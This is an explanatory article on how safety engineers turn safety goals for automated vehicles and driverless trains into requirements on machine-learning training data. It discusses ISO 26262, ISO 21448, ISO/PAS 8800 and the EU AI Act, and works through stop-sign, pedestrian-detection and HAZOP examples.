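# Finding gaps in training data from safety goals: data requirements for machine-learning perception

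## Perception models, safety goals and the operating domain

A perception model is software that turns readings from a camera, radar or laser scanner into a description of what is around a vehicle, such as pedestrians, road signs or railway track. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for recognising these things, and it tends to do badly in conditions that the examples left out. To catch such omissions early, engineers can start from safety goals, which state what the vehicle must never do. They work out from these goals which conditions the training data must contain, then compare that list with the examples they have. Most published work on this method concerns automated driving, with a smaller share on railways. Its vocabulary comes from both machine learning and safety engineering.

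### What goes into a perception model and what comes out

An automatic emergency brake, for example, has to stop a car before it hits a pedestrian. Its camera sends the perception model a stream of images, each a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of every pixel. For each image, the model outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. It might ignore every box that scores below 0.5 and brake if any remaining box marks a pedestrian in the car's path.

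A false negative is a pedestrian the model doesn't draw a box around, and a false positive is a box with no pedestrian in it. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but also produces more false positives, so changing the threshold alone doesn't improve the braking system.

Most current perception models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, people, often with software help, mark the correct boxes on a large collection of images, and these marks are called labels. A training program then runs the model on an image, measures how far the model's output is from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole collection, usually many times, without anyone supplying a definition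 of a pedestrian.

Developers split their labelled images into three sets. Training data determine the parameters. Validation data guide the choices that developers make along the way, such as when to stop training or which of several candidate models to keep. Test data stay out of the process until the end, when they give an estimate of how the finished model will do on new images. The separation matters because a model can overfit, meaning that it captures accidental details of its training images that do not carry over to the road. (Safety engineers use "validation" differently, for a check that a whole system does the job people need it to do.)

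A model can score well on the test set despite a gap in its training data, because the training, validation and test sets often come from the same collection. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 images, and in 500 of them a low sun shines into the lens. A random tenth set aside for testing will contain about 50 such images out of 10,000. A model that fails on all 50 loses half a percentage point of its overall score. If the collection has no low-sun images, the failure does not affect the score.

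### Hazards, goals and triggering conditions

Safety engineering starts with hazards. In ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, a hazard is something that could hurt people because the system under study malfunctions, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes it more concretely as a system event or state that can cause a crash. For the brake, one hazard is that the car fails to slow down when a pedestrian is in its path. Another is that it brakes hard when nobody is there and a lorry is close behind.

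A safety goal is a top-level statement of what the system must do or avoid so that a hazard does not cause unacceptable risk. For example, a goal could be that the car shall brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian in its path. Engineers refine the goal, level by level, into requirements on particular pieces of hardware and software.

No brake can meet that goal everywhere, so designers declare an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the brake to work. The term in standards is operational design domain (ODD). This brake might be intended for city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. Its developers would then need night scenes in their data, but not snow scenes.

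A triggering condition is a circumstance inside the operating domain that makes a system behave unsafely even though nothing in it is broken. Low sun facing the camera is a typical example. Glare hides the pedestrian, the model outputs no bounding box, and the car does not brake. Heavy snow would not be a triggering condition for this brake, because the designers never claimed that it works in snow, but the car should still have some way of detecting snow.

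### What the three ISO documents require

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming mistake. Manufacturers must identify hazards and rate each one by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Hazards that need no special safety management are labelled QM. A safety goal takes the level of its hazard, and every requirement derived from the goal inherits it. The level determines how rigorous development must be. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to types of test. Finally, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a documented argument linking the hazards to the goals, requirements and test results.

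Low sun falls under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers unsafe behaviour without a fault. Developers must search for scenarios in which the limits of sensors or algorithms, or foreseeable misuse, lead to a hazard, and reduce the risk in those they find. They must also argue, against measurable acceptance criteria, that the remaining risk, including that from scenarios nobody has thought of, is small enough. Salay and Czarnecki examined the draft standard in 2018 and found that it worked at the level of the whole vehicle and gave no requirements for developing the software itself.

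ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a publicly available specification (PAS), addresses AI directly. A PAS needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. According to ISO (2024), it covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and the risk from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It concentrates on machine learning. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system and build an argument that it meets them. The contents list that ISO (2024) released includes a separate clause on data, with headings for dataset requirements and for dataset safety analysis, a structured search for shortcomings of a dataset that could lead to a violated safety requirement. Within weeks of its publication, the British standards body BSI released *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked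 application to object detection.

ISO will replace the 2024 document with a series of full international standards. It moved the document to the stage it labels "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, and on 16 March it recorded a proposal for a second part in the same PAS format as abandoned. On 7 October it registered projects for ISO 8800-1, on definitions and concepts (ISO, 2026), and ISO 8800-2, on general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle (ISO, 2026). Registration only opens the drafting, so engineers still work from the 2024 edition. The scope of Part 2 leaves requirements specific to machine learning to later parts. The German standards body, DIN, lists a companion project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), with a start date of 2 June.

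### Data gaps in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets rules for the data behind AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 10*, paragraph 2(h) obliges developers to identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and how to address them. Paragraph 2(e) also requires them to assess whether the necessary datasets are available, large enough and suitable. Under paragraph 3, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Paragraph 4 comes close to the idea of an operating domain by requiring datasets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The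 Article prescribes no method for finding a gap and no threshold for what counts as one.

It does not bind carmakers directly either. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the vehicle approval laws and the directive on railway interoperability. Under Article 2(2), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 generally apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B. Article 10 is not among them. Its content can still apply indirectly, because Articles 102 to 112 include amendments to the sector laws that require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. Recital 44 of the 2026 regulation describes this arrangement for aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 of the Act make a similar one for motor vehicles. A duty to look for data gaps would therefore apply to the pedestrian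 brake through future vehicle rules.

The application dates also changed in 2026. Recital 40 of the same regulation gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under Annex I. Article 10 will still not bind cars directly after these dates, because Article 2(2) excludes cars from it.

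### Whether training data can serve as a specification

Data enter the safety argument because perception lacks the specification that safety engineers normally rely on. If the requirement for conventional code is "apply full braking when the time to collision falls below one second", a reviewer can check the code against it line by line. A comparable requirement for recognising a pedestrian is hard to write, because people use wheelchairs, carry umbrellas, push prams and step out from behind vans. Salay and Czarnecki point to evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest, which is why developers use machine learning for this task.

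The two researchers estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 engineers could still use without a specification or a readable implementation. For each ASIL, they gave recommended methods a weight of 1 and highly recommended methods a weight of 2, then calculated the weighted share that remained usable and averaged it over the four levels. With a readable implementation but no specification, the share was 50% for verification methods and 52% for testing methods. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, it was 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A neural network for pedestrian detection lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, a case they did not score. The figures rest on the researchers' own judgement of which methods apply, and they do not measure accidents. Still, they explain why a missing specification worries safety engineers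 at least as much as the opacity of neural networks does.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is a finite and necessarily incomplete list of cases, with no guarantee that it represents what the car will meet. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous cases, because they are often rare. Training also doesn't count as verification, because it fits the model to those same examples.

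Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, start from the same missing specification but take the opposite approach. They borrow from aviation software, where high-level requirements state what a program must do and low-level requirements tell the programmer how to do it. In machine learning, nobody writes low-level requirements for behaviour. The training data, learning algorithm and model structure determine the behaviour instead, so Banks and Ashmore treat the data as an abstract form of those requirements. They adapt the checks that aviation engineers apply to low-level requirements into nine areas in which an engineer needs confidence. The data should relate to the intent of the high-level requirements, be free of bias, be sufficient, be correct in form and meaning, cover abnormal as well as normal behaviour, be self-consistent, conform to standards, suit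 the computer that will run the model, and be verifiable.

Banks and Ashmore use the example of a fictional drone whose neural network must recognise from its sensors that it has landed on an unprepared strip. If the developers could collect landings only in some kinds of weather, the shortage of data for other weather may restrict where the drone can operate until they collect more. To cover abnormal behaviour, the data should include landings in which one sensor is wrong, such as an altimeter stuck at 100 feet when every other sensor indicates touchdown, but it would be unreasonable to require landings with three simultaneous failures. A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce the same readings as flight, in which case identical readings have contradictory labels and the drone may need another sensor. Banks and Ashmore report no trial of their checklist on a real dataset.

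The two views require different work from an engineer. Engineers who follow Banks and Ashmore treat the dataset as a requirements document. If it lacks a condition, a requirement is missing, and they must add data for that condition or restrict the system's use. For those who follow Salay and Czarnecki, even a well-reviewed dataset is never enough to complete the safety case, and they must also write down whatever can be specified. In the 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, a property that software can use to reject false positives.

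The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because even the checklist depends on something outside the data. A dataset with no night images can be consistent, correctly labelled and otherwise sound. A reviewer finds the omission only by comparing the dataset with a requirement that the brake must work at night. Banks and Ashmore allow for this by linking the data to the high-level requirements. The 2017 paper reaches a similar conclusion, that engineers may be unable to specify a pedestrian completely but can specify what the training, validation and test sets must contain, check the sets against that specification, and use coverage as a proxy for the completeness they cannot prove.

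Salay and Czarnecki have the stronger argument about what remains after such a check. Even a dataset that passes every review contains finitely many examples, and the model's behaviour between them stays uncertain. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, because the number of possible combinations of conditions grows too fast. In those cases they also recommend safeguards outside the model, such as using two pedestrian recognisers built on different models and training sets. A disagreement between the two indicates that one of them may be wrong.

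## How a safety goal becomes a data requirement

Engineers derive a data requirement from a safety goal in several steps. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through them for a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. The BSI example starts from the number of signs the car may miss and ends with five requirements on images.

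In the example, a camera sends frames (single video images) to a road-sign detector. A database collects the detections over time, along with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses this data to control the car.

### From missed signs to frames and metres

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. No detector is perfect, so safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use this example and suggest comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing the permitted misses by the number of stop signs along a typical 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

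As the car approaches a sign, the camera records it in many frames, and the detector gives a result for each. The decision component can stop the car even if some of these results are wrong. The system architect works out how many correct frames it needs, given the frame rate and the way it weighs evidence. The engineers also need to know how far away the car must detect a sign, which depends on its top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. From these factors, Hawkins derives three safety requirements for the detector:

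- It shall correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the probability that it reports one shall be less than 1% in each frame.
- It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Position matters because a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to cars that are leaving. A car that places the sign on the main carriageway could brake unnecessarily. The limit on false detections is given here in Paterson and colleagues' wording, which is clearer than the BSI text. The BSI text requires that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists, which, taken literally, would allow false detections in 98% of frames.

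Hawkins gives no values for the permitted misses, the frame rate or the car's speed, so a reader can't recompute the 95% or the 80 metres. If we assume the car takes one second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it could stop within 80 metres from about 43 mph, but would need about 147 metres from 60 mph. The 80 metres would then be enough only if the operating domain excluded faster roads. At an assumed 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% per frame would produce a phantom sign about every three seconds, so the decision component would have to ignore detections that appear in only one frame.

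### Turning the safety requirements into a score for the model

Developers next restate the safety requirements as measurements they can make on a model. For example, intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box matches the labelled one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Developers choose a minimum IoU, often 0.5, for a box to count as correct.

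Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, between 0 and 1, is the average precision. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this value over all classes, such as types of road sign. If stop signs are the only class, mAP equals average precision unless developers also average over several IoU limits.

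Hawkins's first ML safety requirement is a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for detecting stop signs. He treats this score as a weighted combination of the three safety requirements and cautions that developers need to understand how the three interact. For example, if a detector finds 90% of the stop signs in a set of frames, never draws a false box, and misses the other 10% at every threshold, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision is 0.90. It meets the ML safety requirement but fails the safety requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames.

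The position requirement can fail in the same way. Suppose the minimum IoU is 0.5 and the software estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box. A box centred on the sign but 29% too small in width and height has an IoU of 0.5, so it counts as correct. For a sign 80 metres away, the software would estimate a distance of about 113 metres, an error of 33 metres when the limit is 1.2 metres. Keeping the error within that limit would take an IoU of about 0.97. A car could also measure distance by other means, such as a laser scanner, but the ML safety requirement doesn't state a minimum IoU.

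To justify the 0.90, Hawkins asks developers to calculate distances from video images and show that a box with too low an IoU also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument also needs the converse, that every box which breaks the limit counts as wrong in the score. Paterson and colleagues name two common ways to validate ML safety requirements. Domain experts can review them, or developers can simulate a system that obeys them and see what happens in a set of driving scenarios. Simulation could expose both of these problems, provided the simulated detector only just met the requirement.

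The second ML safety requirement concerns robustness, which here means that the model still reaches 0.90 as conditions vary. Hawkins lists six features:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Hidden part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

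Engineers choose such features by examining the operating domain and finding out in simulation or the laboratory which ones make models fail. Any feature they leave out will also be missing from data requirements based on the list.

### Why each condition needs its own requirement

A detector that averages 95% accuracy across frames can still miss more stop signs than a safety goal allows. Suppose a car meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss only one, or 0.5%. Suppose also that it travels at 20 metres a second and its camera records 30 frames a second, so each sign appears in 120 frames over the last 80 metres. That makes 24,000 frames in total, and a detector that is right in 95% of them is wrong in 1,200.

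A detector that scores exactly 95% can still let the car stop at all 200 signs if its errors are spread evenly, because it then misses each sign in only six frames. But if the same number of errors falls on just ten signs, the detector misses those signs in every frame and the car may drive past all ten, which is one sign in twenty, or ten times the budget.

Errors can easily cluster this way because the frames of one sign share similar light, weather and obstructions. Suppose ten of the 200 signs stand against a low sun and the training data contain no such images. This gap could account for all 1,200 errors. A separate requirement for low sun would give those ten signs their own score of 0%, which good results on the other 190 could not raise.

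Hawkins's robustness requirement is that the model shall achieve the mAP over the listed features and ranges, which could mean one score for all the images together or a separate score for each condition. His own test suggests separate scores. He added artificial haze of increasing strength to the images and found that the chosen model kept a mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

Scoring each condition separately isn't enough, because a detector can average 95% over foggy frames and still miss one foggy sign in twenty in every frame. The requirement has to count signs as well as frames. For instance, the requirement could be that in each condition the detector must find at least 99.5% of signs, each in enough frames for the car to stop in time. To be 95% confident that the miss rate in a condition is below 0.5%, a developer would have to test about 600 independent signs without a miss.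 Six conditions would take about 3,600 signs, however many frames show each one.

Engineers also have to decide whether a rare condition needs the same miss-rate limit as a common one. If four of the 200 signs stand in fog, a miss rate of 10% in fog adds only 0.4 misses per 1,000 miles, which might fit the overall budget. But the chance of a miss at each foggy junction would be 20 times the budgeted 0.5%. Applying the same limit in every condition avoids this, though it may require many more examples of rare conditions.

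### Five requirements on the data

Hawkins groups the data requirements under four properties:

- **Relevance.** All images shall be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera, including its type and mounting position. All road signs in the images shall be signs found on UK roads.
- **Accuracy.** Every bounding box shall contain the whole sign, including any hidden part.
- **Balance.** There shall be an equal number of samples for each sign in the UK's 2016 traffic sign regulations.
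- **Completeness.** There shall be samples for each viable combination of the six features in the robustness requirement.

The completeness requirement is the most useful for finding gaps because it specifies the conditions the data must cover. Counting the images for each combination of conditions shows which combinations are missing, and Hawkins's own check found too few samples with heavy rain. However, one image per combination would satisfy the requirement, and someone has to decide which of the 1,728 possible combinations are viable.

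Poor datasets could meet the other requirements too. Ten images of every sign would satisfy the balance requirement. A box around the entire image would satisfy the accuracy requirement, because it contains the whole sign. The reviewer would have to decide what counts as "sufficiently representative".

A larger problem is that neither the six features nor the data requirements include distance, so the 80-metre figure is left out. If every stop sign in a dataset were within 20 metres, a reviewer could object only that the images were not sufficiently representative. A sign at 80 metres appears a quarter as wide as one at 20 metres, so the dataset would lack the small, distant signs that the car has to recognise to stop in time.

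ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements. To find an omission like this, engineers need to trace the links upwards from each data requirement to the safety requirement it serves, and downwards from each condition and number in the safety requirements to a data requirement that covers it. Only the downward check would show that no data requirement covers the 80 metres.

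### Wording a data requirement so that a gap shows

A requirement can be easy to check and still miss a gap in the data. One example comes from *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm. It requires at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, for training and validating a semantic segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. In the paper's test cases, a set of 11,000 annotated images passes, a set of 9,000 fails, and a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated also fails.

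In their case study, Abbaspour and colleagues ask reviewers to make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating domain, but the pass rule is based only on the number of images and annotations. A set of 10,000 annotated daytime images would therefore pass, even though they give missing night images as an example of incomplete data for a system that has to work at night.

A better version would set a minimum for each combination of conditions. For the emergency brake described earlier, it might read: "For every combination of lighting (day, dusk, night) and weather (dry, rain), the training data shall contain at least 1,500 fully annotated images from at least 50 separate drives." The number of drives matters because, at 30 frames a second, 1,500 images could come from 50 seconds of one drive and show almost the same scene. A second requirement would set minimums for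 the validation data.

The table below compares an invented set of 11,000 annotated images with the minimum number required. The set meets the original requirement but is 4,000 images short of the new one.

| Condition | Images available | Minimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 7,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Day, rain | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Dusk, dry | 900 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Dusk, rain | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
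| Night, dry | 700 | 1,500 | 800 |
| Night, rain | 100 | 1,500 | 1,400 |

The second Qualcomm requirement is that the dataset include annotated pedestrians whose occlusion, the share of the pedestrian hidden by something else, is at most 70%. In the tests, 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible therefore passes, even though it contains no pedestrians partly hidden by objects such as parked cars.

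The requirement needs minimum numbers of partly hidden pedestrians, as well as an upper limit on how much of each pedestrian may be hidden. For example, it could read, "In each combination of lighting and weather, the training data shall contain at least 500 pedestrians who are up to 30% hidden and at least 500 who are between 30% and 70% hidden." Fully visible pedestrians would not count towards either figure. The upper limit may be justified, because people find it hard to label someone they can barely see. But a child who steps out from behind a van is almost completely hidden at first. If developers leave such examples out, they should record the omission and say how the car will handle these cases.

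The figures of 1,500, 50 and 500 are assumptions, and a real project would have to justify its own. A useful data requirement generally specifies a condition from the operating domain, a minimum quantity, the unit to count, the ML safety requirement it serves and the dataset it applies to. Hawkins, for example, wants balanced classes in the development data but not in the verification data, which he uses for the final independent test. People outside the development team create the verification data and include extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The metadata must also record the condition, because nobody can count night images in a collection that doesn't record the time or the lighting.

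### Pedestrian crossings, motorway lanes and railways

An earlier derivation handled two of these points better. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues began with the requirement that a car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their operating domain was UK roads in daylight and variable weather. They required the detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away and to place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

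They chose 50 metres as a comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h on a damp road, assuming the car slows by about 20 km/h every second. Braking at that rate takes 25 metres, so the car can continue at 60 km/h for about 1.5 seconds before it has to brake.

The detector also could not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame in five. This allows more missed frames than the 95% requirement in the stop-sign example, but it applies to each pedestrian individually. A detector that missed the same person in every frame would fail the requirement, however well it detected everyone else.

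Gauerhof and colleagues turned the distance into a data requirement by asking for images from a sufficient range of distances to the crossing. They also required bounding boxes to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian, which closes the loophole in the stop-sign accuracy requirement. The weak point is that they gave no numbers for "sufficient", a word they also used for the range of environments, pedestrians, occlusion and sensor faults.

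They then compared their requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. Despite the vague wording of the requirements, they found many gaps. JAAD contained no pelican crossings, a British type with traffic lights. It had no people with umbrellas, no people with disabilities and no fog, even though fog was part of the operating domain. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. In each of these cases, the researchers knew what to look for from the operating domain or a stated distance. Where JAAD did contain some examples, such as partly hidden pedestrians, they could not tell from the word "sufficient" whether there were enough.

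A model trained on JAAD performed badly on small figures. Its log-average miss rate, which summarises the share of pedestrians missed at different rates of false positives, was 46.78% for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 7.96% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. This fits the shortage of distant pedestrians, but it doesn't prove that the shortage was the cause, because small figures contain less detail regardless of the training data.

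*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the upper part of the chain. The system it studies keeps a car in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres a second. The top requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, the paper derives a requirement that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. That is about 1.4 seconds at the 100 frames a second implied by other figures in the paper. The limit applies to consecutive frames because a limit on the average error could still allow a long run of large errors.

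Engineers write each requirement for the ML component in a fixed form, with fields for the context, the metric, the acceptance threshold, the number of inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. The context is a partial operational domain, a subset of the operating domain such as driving in sunshine. Engineers add more partial domains, such as driving in rain, until the domains together cover everything that could affect the model. If they decide that a factor such as air temperature is irrelevant, they record the decision so that a reviewer can challenge it.

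The final number still involved judgement. The calculation, which assumed that errors become more likely as they persist, gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973. After accounting for safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline test results, Shahbeigi and colleagues chose 0.889. That allows about four times as many errors, 11.1% instead of 2.7%. They left the full derivation for later work, so readers can't check whether the safeguards justify the difference.

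The position requirement also has inconsistent units. It limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is above the original limit.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also explain why a gap in the data is hard to express as a failure probability. If a model fails whenever a certain condition occurs, its probability of failure in that condition is 1 until someone fixes it. They conclude that developers have to eliminate such failures before release, but they leave deriving dataset requirements to future work.

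Railway engineers are still debating what the safety goals for driverless trains should be. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list three typical ones. The train shall recognise dangerous objects in the space it needs to pass through, recognise people in that space or close enough for the passing train to pull them in, and avoid unjustified emergency braking.

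How reliable recognition has to be depends on which estimate of human performance engineers compare it with. The simple assumption that humans make one error per 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target, but Thomas and Conrad cite accident research in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Researchers in the German project safe.trAIn consider a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to respond, so a long encounter with many frames counts the same as a short one. The system still needs to meet the target in each condition, because otherwise all the failures could occur in one of them, such as in tunnels.

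Thomas and Conrad find that engineers usually don't refine the perception requirements below this level, but leave them implicit in the datasets used for training and testing. Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operating domain into many small parts, called micro operational design domains, and writing requirements for each. Engineers would then check that the training data represent each part properly and that the system performs well in it. These parts resemble the partial domains in the lane-keeping study, but the method adds an explicit check on the data. Thomas and Conrad did not try it on a railway dataset.

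### What remains unsettled

These differences reflect a lack of agreed methods. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found no generally accepted definition of robustness. Many studies deal with one aspect, such as image noise or deliberate attacks, and ignore the wider operating conditions. Two teams could therefore each call their model robust after testing it against different things.

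The survey also found few practical methods for traceability. Existing guidance calls for linking system requirements to ML safety requirements but gives little detail on how to do it or how to judge the result. Retraining makes traceability harder because it can change the model's behaviour while the requirements stay the same. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest recording with each link why meeting the lower requirement helps to meet the higher one. In the stop-sign example, engineers would have to explain how a mAP of 0.90 ensures detection in 95% of frames.

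High recall doesn't make a detector safe, because the consequences of a miss depend on where it happens. Missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty road than in heavy traffic, but mAP counts both misses equally.

Labels are also a source of uncertainty. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Results may differ for road images, but the finding suggests that a requirement for correct labels should include a precise definition of each class and a way to measure agreement.

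Words such as "sufficient", "correct" and "consistent" mean little without something to compare the data with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one study that addressed this. That study's method lists the relevant concepts in a subject area and their variations, partly using text-analysis software, and compares the list with a dataset. The position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes a similar benchmark to identify gaps in a dataset for concepts that are hard to define, such as "pedestrian". Such a list could show that a dataset has no wheelchair users, but engineers would still have to decide how many examples are enough.

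## Finding the conditions that the data must contain

A data requirement can only cover conditions that someone has thought of, and in the stop-sign example nobody had listed distance. Engineers can search for conditions systematically instead of relying on what occurs to them. They have adapted most of the search methods from older branches of safety engineering, and ISO/PAS 8800 makes such a search part of building a dataset.

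### The dataset lifecycle and its nine properties

Abbaspour and colleagues describe the standard's dataset lifecycle in six phases. Developers write the requirements, design the dataset, implement it by collecting and labelling data, verify it, validate it, and maintain it as roads and vehicles change. Verification checks the data against the written requirements, while validation checks that the data suit their intended use. A dataset with 1,500 rainy night images can pass verification against a requirement for 1,500 and still fail validation if the images do not resemble the rain the car will drive in.

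The requirements come from three sources. Developers first map every AI safety requirement and every aspect of the operating domain to one or more dataset requirements, which creates the traceability described earlier. They then go through a list of desirable properties and work out what each one means for this dataset. Finally, they carry out safety analyses of the requirements, the design and the implementation, and add requirements for any weakness they find. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers dataset safety analysis before the development of requirements.

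Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from the standard. The definitions here follow their summary, with examples for the emergency brake:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels are right to within a known error | Boxes cut off pedestrians' feet |
| Completeness | Data and metadata cover the operating domain, critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | There are no night images |
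| Correctness | Data correspond to the real phenomenon | Simulated rain leaves the road dry |
| Independence | No information leaks between training, validation and test sets | Neighbouring video frames are in different sets |
| Integrity | Data are free of corruption from storage or processing | A conversion error scrambles the colours |
| Representativeness | The mix of data reflects the operating domain | Nine drives in ten are from one city |
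| Temporality | Developers account for the age of the data and for change | All images predate electric scooters |
| Traceability | Developers can reconstruct how they used the data | Nobody knows which version trained the model |
| Verifiability | Objective checks of the data are possible | The only criterion is "enough variety" |

Completeness and representativeness are the properties most directly relevant to missing conditions, and they can conflict. In the earlier collection, 500 of the 100,000 images show low sun. Suppose that proportion matches how often the car encounters low sun. Requiring 1,500 low-sun images for completeness would then make the collection less representative. Developers may therefore want extra low-sun images for training and a separate, representative set for estimating overall performance.

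Public datasets give little help with either property. Abbaspour and colleagues examined the documentation of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used driving datasets. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness, partly because none of the three had stated coverage targets. A developer who downloads one of these datasets therefore still has to work out which conditions it should contain.

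### HAZOP, from guideword to requirement

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group takes a description of how something should be and asks what would happen if it were different. Chemical engineers developed the method for process plants, where the group might consider a pipe with no flow, less flow or the wrong liquid. The prompts "no", "less" and "wrong" are called guidewords. *Data Safety Guidance* (2016), from the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, recommends guidewords for finding risks in many kinds of data. It cites a Qantas 737 that was nose-heavy on take-off from Perth in 2014, mainly because of incorrect passenger data.

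For training data, the group would include perception engineers, safety engineers and people who know how the labelling works. They list the parameters of one data requirement, such as lighting, distance and labels, and combine each parameter with each guideword. For every combination that makes sense, they ask how the data could end up that way, what the car would then do and which new requirement would prevent it.

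The earlier requirement for the emergency brake asked for at least 1,500 fully annotated images, from at least 50 drives, in each of six combinations of lighting and weather. A HAZOP of that requirement might produce these rows, in which the numbers are illustrative:

| Guideword | Problem in the data | Unsafe outcome | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Rainy night images contain no pedestrians, because few people were out | The model misses someone crossing in the rain and the car does not brake | At least 500 different pedestrians in each combination |
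| Less | Few pedestrians are more than 20 metres away | The model detects people too late for the car to stop | At least 150 of the 500 are 25 to 50 metres away |
| More | Nearly all pedestrians are on zebra crossings | The model relies on the stripes and misses people elsewhere | At least 250 of the 500 are away from marked crossings |
| Part of | Boxes cover only the upper half of people behind parked cars | The software estimates twice the true distance and the car brakes late | Every box covers the whole body, including hidden parts |
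| As well as | Frames from one drive are in the test set as well as the training set | Test scores are too high, and developers release an unsafe model | All frames from one drive go into the same set |
| Wrong | A camera clock is wrong, so the metadata label day images as night | The night count passes, but the model misses people in the dark | Developers check the recorded lighting against image brightness |

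The first row exposes a flaw in the original wording. It counts images, so 1,500 pictures of empty, wet streets would satisfy it.

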